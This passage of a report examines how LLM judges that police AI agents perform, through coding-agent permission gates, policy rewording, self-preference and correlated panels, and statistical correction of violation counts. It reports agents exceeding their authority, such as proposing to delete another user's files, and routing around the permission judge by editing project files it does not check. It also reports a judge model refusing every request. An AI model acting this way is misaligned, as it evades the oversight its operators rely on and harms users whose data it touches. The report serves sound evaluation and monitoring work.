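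The 17% is a rough figure because it amounts to about nine of 52 actions. The true rate for actions like these could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 17% may also be too favourable, because the set included only dangers that a person had noticed, either an employee who refused the action or someone who flagged it afterwards, and because Anthropic also used the set to choose between designs.

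Anthropic has since given the judge more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that these and other changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks beforehand, but the new version still caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed. The judge blocked 89% of the planted commands in the comparison with 1,053 testers during this same period.

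### When nobody has stated the rule

An independent test of the March version produced far worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each task made clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent could go. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of those that exceeded its authority were not blocked.

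Part of the problem was that 37% of the actions never reached the judge. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often edited a project file to get the same effect, and the judge does not check such edits. Among the 160 actions it did see, the judge still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of task and do not see a contradiction. Anthropic tested ordinary actions and dangers that people had noticed, while Ji's team deliberately looked for the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

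Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found out why judges fail on these tasks, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer models and three products. The judges approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. None of them blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

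In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the judge approved. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had said so. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated whose files, which environment and which component the agent could touch. They had the same judges assess the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

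| Product | Missed without the rule | Missed with the rule | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence came from the answer key, so these results assume a user who states the boundary perfectly. Even so, missed violations and false alarms both fell, whereas a judge that becomes stricter usually raises more false alarms. This is consistent with the judges having guessed at the rule before. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the sentence included, none proposed an unauthorised action.

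The missing rule only partly explains the errors made by the judge in Claude Code. Anthropic instructs the judge to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and gives the example of an agent that guesses which job the user meant by "cancel my job". A judge that followed those instructions should have blocked many of the vague cases. An organisation could write a similar default into its own policy, but this result suggests a judge will apply a specific limit more reliably than a general instruction to be careful.

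### How much does the judge model matter?

Without the rule, a stronger model did not solve the problem. Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced each product's judge with a stronger model from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second look, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

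A block can therefore mean that the judge produced no verdict. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found this on a larger scale. They asked two versions of the open model Qwen3.5 to list the requirements and the evidence along with the verdict. The larger version returned output the software could not read in about 50 of 160 cases, and the smaller one in about 120. The software blocked all of these cases, which made the judges look highly protective. Forcing the answers into a fixed format produced a readable verdict every time, although some of those verdicts were wrong.

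When judges have both the rule and the evidence, their accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. Jing and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the same action was sometimes permitted and sometimes forbidden. A refund, for instance, is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. The larger Qwen3.5 and a model that OpenAI built for applying written policies each judged all 160 cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because a forbidden refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

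The researchers also tested the models on 1,215 requests under access rules written in formal policy languages, for which software can compute the right answer. The larger Qwen3.5 was right 99.1% of the time and wrongly approved only 1 of 448 forbidden requests. OpenAI's policy model fell to 84.2%, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 valid requests, including an employee's request for access to an expense she had submitted. The smaller Qwen3.5 scored 69.4% and approved 261 of the forbidden requests.

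Models also differed in the coding tasks after Yang, Zhou and colleagues stated the rule. Across nine models given the same test, the average miss rate fell from 58% to 9% with the rule, and to 1% when the judges were also given the tool results and the owner of each file. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which Codex uses as its judge, still blocked 38% of authorised actions when it had the rule without that extra information. The airline should therefore give its judge the fare conditions and a definition of "promise" before comparing models, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure how well each model guesses them.

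## Would a different wording or a different judge give a different verdict?

The airline can word its definition of "promise" in many ways and choose from many models to judge by it. A test usually uses only one wording and one judge, so a high score doesn't show how much either choice mattered. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 test conversations. The airline then rewords the refund rule without changing its meaning, and the judge corrects five mistakes but makes five new ones. It still scores 90%, although ten verdicts have changed. If a customer complains about one of those ten conversations, the airline's answer will depend on which wording it used.

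In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges against three requirements. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts. Making the policy stricter or looser should change verdicts in the right direction. Verdicts should be unstable only in cases that people also find unclear. The researchers included the second requirement because a judge that ignored the policy altogether would meet the first.

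### Rewording the same rule

In one of the study's examples, the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" has the equivalent version "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." The researchers made other versions by using synonyms or moving an exception to the front. The airline could move the exception in "Do not promise a refund on a non-refundable ticket unless the airline has cancelled the flight" by writing "If the airline has cancelled the flight, the agent may promise a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Otherwise it may not." Three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the original's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features.

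The judges read up to 500 traces and decided whether the agent's conduct was safe under a policy with six prohibitions, such as facilitating fraud. Four of the judges were small, cheap models of the kind that companies use to check agents at volume. A model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also reran the original prompt and subtracted the changes they saw there:

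excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on an identical rerun

If rewording changes 20 of 200 verdicts (10%) and an identical rerun changes 12 (6%), the excess flip rate is 4%.

| Judge | Changed on identical rerun | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exception moved | Changed when strict policy became lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
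| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (larger model) | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In their summary, Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest excess, but Gemini's was 10.4%. Gemini also returned many answers that the software couldn't read, which the table leaves out. Moving an exception had the largest effect on three of the four small judges. A judge with a low excess can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini changed about one verdict in fifteen when the prompt stayed the same.

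In one case, an agent republished copyrighted material from a public-health website, and the copyright notice was in the trace. Human annotators labeled this safe. DeepSeek passed the agent in all three runs with the original policy, and again when only the policy's sentence structure changed. It failed the agent for not checking whether it had permission to republish when the policy was reworded with synonyms or had its exception moved to the front.

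Some of these changes in verdict may be more reasonable than the study suggests. One synonym version of the privacy rule forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". A lawyer might object that a manager can authorise the release of a record without the consent of the person it describes. A verdict that changes because a sentence was switched from active to passive is harder to defend.

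The judges did respond to real changes. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four small judges changed 398 verdicts, 397 of them from "unsafe" to "safe". This test was fairly easy, because the two policies also told the judge which way to lean in borderline cases. For every judge, the real change moved at least three times as many verdicts as the cosmetic changes did, which suggests that the reactions were not comparable in strength, as the researchers describe them. But someone looking at a single changed verdict can't tell which kind of change caused it.

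### Are only the unclear cases unstable?

For the third requirement, the researchers called a case clear if its strict and lenient human labels agreed. Among the four small judges, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases with an equivalent wording. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because moving an exception to the front might draw attention to it. Excluding those rewordings, the range is 15% to 34%.

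These percentages are shares of the changed verdicts, so they don't mean that up to 43% of clear cases received a new verdict. They also include changes that would have happened on an identical rerun. The excess flip rate avoids both problems. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, it was 2.7% to 3.7% on clear cases and 3.3% to 4.0% on unclear ones. Rewording changed verdicts on clear cases almost as often as on unclear ones, so the airline can't assume that it would affect only borderline conversations.

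The stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on an identical rerun. It still gets a "fragile" rating on the study's overall score, mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent wording. That rating seems harsh, because if rewording added no changes, these were probably random variation. The airline could reduce such variation by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. But one strong model isn't enough to show that stronger judges are generally unaffected by rewording.

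An organisation should run this test on its own rulebook, because results from one policy may not hold for another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under the first policy (1.1% across the equivalent rewordings) and the largest under a second (6.1%). Neither policy had the hundreds of clauses that a real rulebook may contain. Even adding a version number and review notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe", although some of those would have changed on a rerun anyway. The airline could write four or five equivalent versions of its refund rule, have the judge apply each one to the same few hundred conversations, and count the verdicts that change.

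### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can also repeat its verdict reliably while giving different evidence for it each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against short lists of rules. Each judge assessed all 320 texts 90 times. On average, the verdicts on a given text and rule agreed more than 99% of the time.

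Shergadwala then extracted the evidence, such as a number or a quotation, from each written reason and measured how often the most common version recurred. Judges repeated their most common word count in only 19% of runs when the rule limited reviews to 200 words, but they repeated their most common evidence in 96% of runs when the rule required a review to mention at least two project examples.

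An unstable count can still support a correct verdict. A 120-word review is within the 200-word limit whether the judge counts 115 or 130, but the same error could produce a wrong verdict for a review close to the limit. Reasons for judgements of tone and style were also unstable, with scores between 35% and 83%. This is less worrying because a judge can quote a different phrase each time to show that a text is "action-oriented", and every quotation may be a fair example.

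A supervisor who reads the judge's reason from one run sees an exact word count and can't tell that the next run would give a different one. Shergadwala recommends leaving such counts to code. The judges in the study were older models, and newer ones may count better.

### Changing the judge

Rhodes and Singer tested what happens when only the judge changes. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had already judged seven models' answers to requests based on published rules. They then had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 judge samples of the same stored answers. They turned the verdicts into a compliance score from 0 to 1 that gives binding rules more weight than recommendations.

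On average, Gemini gave scores 0.037 higher than Claude's, and GPT-5.4 gave scores 0.098 lower. The judges differed most on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, whose scores varied by 0.216. But Gemini and GPT-5.4 ranked the seven models identically, and their ranking differed from Claude's only in the order of two models that were 0.02 apart.

The choice of judge also affected the most serious result. On 40 requests that tested the binding rules in OpenAI's own specification, GPT-4o committed 9 violations according to Gemini, 14 according to Claude and 17 according to GPT-5.4. Two Claude models, tested on Anthropic's rules, had at most 2 violations in 27 requests under any judge. All three judges found that GPT-4o broke its developer's rules much more often than the Claude models broke theirs, but their estimates of its violation rate ranged from 22% to 42%.

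This makes it safer to rank systems than to certify that one meets a fixed threshold. Suppose the airline will only buy an agent that scores at least 0.75. An agent that scores 0.70 with one judge could score 0.81 with a more lenient judge and 0.59 with a stricter one, if its score varied as much as Gemma's did. The same agent could then pass or fail depending on which judge the supplier chose. A certificate should at least identify the judge, its version and the exact policy text, and give the range of scores from several judges.

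Rankings can also change with the judge or the wording. The seven models' scores were mostly too far apart for a moderate shift in strictness to reorder them, but two similar agents could easily swap places. Judges also don't shift every score equally. As a judge, Gemini raised the scores of six of the seven models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.087. To compare this month's agent with last month's, the airline should use the same judge and wording for both. When it replaces the judge, it can have the new one read stored conversations from earlier months, as Rhodes and Singer did, instead of running the old agent again.

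### When the judge and the agent have the same maker

A supplier might use its own model as the judge. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) centred their test on this arrangement in *SpecEval*. They wrote requests to probe each statement in a developer's published rules, had the developer's model answer them, and had the same model judge whether the answers complied. Anthropic's model judged 81.6% of its own answers compliant, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These figures can't be used to rank the companies fairly or to estimate violations in everyday use, because the companies' rules differ and the researchers chose requests that ranged from poor to good tests of each rule.

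Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgement. A failure is therefore quite informative, but a pass is weaker evidence because the judge may overlook its own mistakes. When they averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies, the scores were similar, which suggests that any favouritism was small. However, one of the three judges always came from the company under test.

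Favouritism is difficult to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers highly because they really are better, so researchers need correct labels to separate quality from bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) got such labels by using requirements that software can check, such as "no commas" or a test that a program must pass. They took only outputs that had failed a requirement and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

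Only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own outputs on simple instructions, but most did on programming tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, while the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is probably so large partly because it seldom passed other models' failures.

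Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when judging. Whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated misunderstanding, the airline's judge misses the agent's violations, but hiding the author's name would not prevent a repeated misunderstanding.

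Judges don't always favour their own model family. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a vote of five other models did, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Rhodes and Singer also checked whether their Claude judge had favoured Claude models. Under the other judges, the two Claude models' scores moved by at most 0.045 relative to the average shift across all seven models, in no consistent direction. An airline whose agent and judge use the same model should test the judge on known violations by that agent, because the judge's accuracy on other systems' outputs could be misleading.

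### Why more judges may add little

Using several judges from different makers may help. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A panel helps less if its members miss the same cases.

Suppose each of three judges misses 20 of every 100 forbidden promises, and the airline stops a reply if any judge flags it. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.8% of the promises (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that 15 of the 100 promises are worded so indirectly that every judge misses them, and that each judge misses another 5 at random. Each judge still misses 20, but at least 15 promises get past all three. Adding more judges would not catch those 15, and would add false alarms.

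Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven makers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time on the main set of 1,000 items. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). On two other sets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

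All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where unrelated mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

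Choosing judges from different makers barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same maker and 0.39 between models from different makers, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the overlap slightly. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges made almost no difference.

Kohli didn't test policy checking, and many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli's task also resembles part of the airline's problem, because deciding whether "I'm sure we'll sort something out for you" is a promise requires judging what one sentence implies.

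A panel of judges may be more useful for reducing the effects of rewording. Weng and colleagues found that rewording changed different judges' verdicts on mostly different cases, so a majority vote could cancel many of those changes, although they didn't test this. The airline could also give one judge several equivalent versions of the rule and take the majority verdict.

Having judges vote doesn't help when the policy itself leads all of them to the same bad verdict. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, the assistant was supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant for giving instructions. The researchers blame both the wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. OpenAI could fix the problem more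 reliably by rewriting the rule than by adding another judge.

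## What do the verdicts say about the true violation rate?

At the end of a month, the airline knows how many conversations its judge flagged, but it wants to know how many broke the policy. The two numbers can differ a lot even when the judge is good.

Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 conversations violate the policy, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99.6%. (These match the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 for its judge of agent actions, but are only plausible values here.) Of the 1,000 violations, the judge flags 830 and misses 170. It also wrongly flags 0.4% of the 99,000 compliant conversations, or 396. That makes 1,226 flags, of which 68% are real violations.

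If only 0.1% of conversations violate the policy, the same judge catches 83 of the 100 violations but still raises about 400 false alarms, so its precision falls to 17%. The middle row below uses the rate from earlier examples, one forbidden promise in 400 conversations.

| True rate | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 830 | 170 | 396 | 1,226 | 68% |
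| 0.25% | 208 | 42 | 399 | 607 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 83 | 17 | 400 | 483 | 17% |

Violations fall by 90% from the first row to the last, but flags fall by only 61%, so an airline that reported its flags would understate its improvement.

The image-sharing company Pinterest has this problem every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it has an LLM label a random sample of content and then estimates the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. As a share of the true rate, the error in the flag count is

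false alarm rate / true rate − (miss rate + false alarm rate)

For the airline at a true rate of 1%, this is 0.004/0.01 − (0.17 + 0.004), or about 0.23, so the flags overstate the violations by 23%. At 0.1% they overstate them by 383%. At about 2.3%, misses and false alarms would cancel out, and the flag count would be correct by coincidence. Misses can lower the count by 17% at most, but the overstatement from false alarms keeps growing as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false alarms, as long as the LLM still catches enough violations.

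### Correcting the count

If the airline knows its judge's error rates, it can work back from the flags to the violations. The flagged rate consists of the violations that the judge caught and the compliant conversations that it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

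Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). With the airline's figures, the correction gives an estimated violation rate of (0.01226 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.00826 / 0.826 = 1%.

The denominator measures how much better the judge is than guessing. If a judge flags compliant conversations at the same rate as violating ones, the denominator is zero and its flags give no information about the true rate.

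The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the specificity is 99.2%, the same 1,226 flags imply a true rate of 0.00426 / 0.822, or about 0.5%. An error of 0.4 percentage points in the specificity therefore halves the estimate. At a specificity of 98.5%, the formula gives −0.3%, which is impossible. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed flags. A negative rate is a useful warning, but an estimate of 0.5% would look plausible even if it were wrong.

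### How well does the airline know its judge's error rates?

To measure sensitivity, the airline could give the judge 60 known violations. If it catches 50, its sensitivity on that test is 83%, but another 60 violations would probably give a different figure. A simple way to get a 95% interval is to add two successes and two failures, making 52 of 64, and then apply the standard formula for a proportion:

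52/64 ± 1.96 × √(0.8125 × 0.1875 / 64) ≈ 0.81 ± 0.10

The sensitivity could therefore be between about 72% and 91%. Lee and colleagues build on this adjustment because it makes intervals from small samples more reliable. Their interval for the true rate also includes the uncertainty about both error rates, which many reports of judge results leave out.

The range of 72% to 91% for the judge's sensitivity moves the airline's corrected rate only between 0.9% and 1.2%. Uncertainty about specificity matters far more. Suppose the judge raises 4 false alarms on 1,000 compliant conversations. By the same method, its false alarm rate is between about 0.1% and 1.1%, so the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.3%. With 40 false alarms on 10,000 compliant conversations, the range for the true violation rate narrows to between 0.8% and 1.1%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing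 up a labelling budget, which in this case gives about twelve compliant conversations for every violation.

In medicine, Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The study that had validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for a false alarm rate based on that one result cuts the estimate by more than half, to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis that put the test's specificity between 98.8% and 99.8%, and the share of people with antibodies between 0%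 and 2.1%.

Even if a test raises no false alarms during validation, most of its positive results may still be wrong. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct, but if it gives one for every 13,000 people without the condition, only 4.9% of positive results are.

Almost every random conversation is compliant, so violations are hard to find. At a true rate of 1%, an expert would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find 60 violations, which would take 300 hours at three minutes each. The airline could instead plant violations to measure sensitivity and use random conversations to measure specificity.

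The experts' labels must also be extremely accurate. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right answer or have a procedure for settling disagreements. But an expert who overlooks a violation that the judge flagged will record a false alarm. If this happens in 4 of 1,000 conversations, the judge will seem to have a specificity of 99.6% even if it never raises a false alarm. Pinterest checks its LLM against the majority vote of three people. Its specialists usually find that the LLM's false alarms are borderline content, so the false alarm rate depends partly on where they draw the line.

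The airline can largely avoid the specificity problem by having an expert check all 1,226 flags, which would take about 61 hours. The expert would be expected to confirm 830 of them, and dividing 830 by the judge's sensitivity of 83% gives 1,000 violations. If the sensitivity is between 72% and 91%, the total is between about 910 and 1,160. But if the expert tends to accept the judge's flags, false alarms will again be counted as violations.

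### Why error rates measured on one mix of cases may fail on another

A judge's false alarm rate depends on the mix of conversations it reviews. Suppose the airline's judge wrongly flags 4% of compliant conversations about refunds and none of the others. If a tenth of compliant conversations concern refunds, its overall false alarm rate is 0.4%. If a month of storms doubles that share to a fifth, the rate rises to 0.8%, although neither the judge nor the agent has changed. With the true violation rate still at 1%, the judge now flags 1,622 conversations. Correcting that count with the old specificity gives an estimated violation rate of about 1.5%, so the airline would look for a fault in an agent that is no worse than before.

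The sensitivity estimate has the same weakness. Seeded violations may be more obvious than real ones, so a judge might catch 83% of the seeded violations but only 60% of the real ones. Correcting with the 83% figure would then underestimate the true rate.

Precision carries over even less well. The airline's judge has a precision of 68%, but it would have a precision above 99% on a test set that was half violations. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, by the software company Arize, advises teams to disclose when they have added extra failures to a test set.

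The error rates can also change when the airline replaces its agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked two small models' answers to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 of one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, barely better than guessing. In one comparison that applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected scores ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The airline's judge is far better, at 0.83, so the correction would magnify a mismatch in error rates much less. But violations at the airline are so rare that even a small change in specificity matters. The airline should therefore measure the error rates again for each new agent.

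The safest way to get error rates that apply to the conversations the airline wants to count is to measure them on a random sample of those conversations. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers for this reason. It normally reports the uncorrected rate and corrects it once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The airline's false alarm rate is a third of its flagged rate, so it should correct the count every month.

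Pinterest also treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect, because labelling errors tend to push the count up when violations are rare. It has the LLM relabel the same items and sends the most influential flags to specialists before accepting the rise as real.

### Combining expert labels with the judge's verdicts

An estimate based only on the experts' labels is imprecise, because a random sample small enough for the airline to afford contains few violations. The judge's verdicts cover every conversation but are biased. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the experts' labels to measure this bias and remove it from the judge's count.

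Suppose an expert labels 2,000 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Expert: violates | Expert: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violates | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Judge: complies | 3 | 1,972 | 1,975 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

In the 2,000 conversations that the expert reviewed, the judge flagged 25 and the expert found 20 violations, so the judge overcounted by 5, or 0.25 percentage points. The judge flagged 1,201 of the other 98,000 conversations, or 1.23%. Subtracting the overcount gives an estimated violation rate of 0.98%.

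The flagged rate in 98,000 conversations has very little sampling error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the overcount. That depends on the 11 conversations where the judge and the expert disagreed, whereas an estimate from the labels alone depends on the 20 violations. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / 2,000 + variance of its verdicts / 98,000)

An improved version called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge's verdicts, here about two thirds. These are the results for the same 2,000 labels:

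| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 1.00% | 0.56–1.44% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.97% | 0.59–1.35% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.98% | 0.64–1.31% |
| PPI++ | 0.98% | 0.70–1.27% |

To match the last interval without the judge, the expert would have to read about 4,600 conversations. (With only 20 violations, all four intervals are approximate.)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. The difference in precision between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ is small for the airline because its judge is good. In the paper's tests with weak judges of which chatbot answer people preferred, 90%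 intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the violation rate and both error rates together, with limits on how bad the judge can be.

When violations are very rare, the judge's verdicts may not help much. At a true rate of 0.1%, the 2,000 labelled conversations would contain about two violations and eight false alarms. The judge's errors would vary more than the violations, and the basic version of prediction-powered inference would give an interval about twice as wide as one from the labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving the verdicts little weight, but its interval would be only about 7% narrower than one from the labels alone.

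The choice of method also depends on whether the labels are recent. If the airline reuses the old labels in the table above in a later month, when the true rate has fallen to 0.1% and the judge flags 0.48% of conversations, prediction-powered inference subtracts the old overcount of 0.25 points and gives 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.09%. It relies only on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But in the month of storms, when the false alarm rate doubled, both methods would give about 1.4% instead of the true 1%. With fresh random labels each month, the airline could use PPI++ without assuming that anything had stayed the same.

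Sometimes the airline only needs to show that the violation rate is below a limit, say 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a limit into a limit on the share of conversations the judge flags. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the airline's judge would flag about 2.05% of conversations. Because the judge's error rates were estimated from only 60 violations and 1,000 compliant conversations, the method lowers the passing mark to about 1.7%. The airline's flagged rate of 1.23% is below that, so it can claim a violation rate under 2%, with at most about a 5% risk of making the claim when it is false. However, in the paper's comparison, every practical method had to estimate the error rates and was therefore less likely to approve a good system than a test that used the exact rates.

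These intervals and tests assume that the airline decides in advance how many conversations to label. If it instead stops labelling once the result looks good, a 95% interval will contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid no matter when the labelling stops. The usual methods also need adjusting if earlier results influence which conversations people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume no such influence.

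### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of drawing 3,000 compliant conversations in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower still. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The general rule is

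upper limit = 3 / number of cases reviewed

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. At the airline, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 violations a month.

The rule holds only if reviewers catch every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials to check how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only a known share of violations, called their sensitivity, the limit becomes 3 / (cases reviewed × sensitivity). At a sensitivity of 83%, the limit from 3,000 clean conversations is about 0.12%. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of violations, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked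 in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be about 0.7%, or 700 violations a month.

With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the automated judge should wrongly flag about 12 of 3,000 compliant conversations. If it flags none, the airline should first check whether the judge is still working properly.

The sample must also be random and come from the period the airline wants to describe. Three thousand clean conversations from a quiet March are weak evidence of the violation rate in a stormy December, or of the rate after the airline updated the agent in April.

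This method is impractical for very low rates. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains an especially serious violation, reviewers would need to spend 15,000 hours reading 300,000 conversations and find no such violation. Yet at a rate of one in 100,000, the airline's agent would commit that violation about once a month. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies ways to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion without ordinary sampling. But its methods estimate how likely a model is to produce one specific output, and an agent can word a forbidden promise in many different ways.

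## How can review keep up with the volume of outputs?

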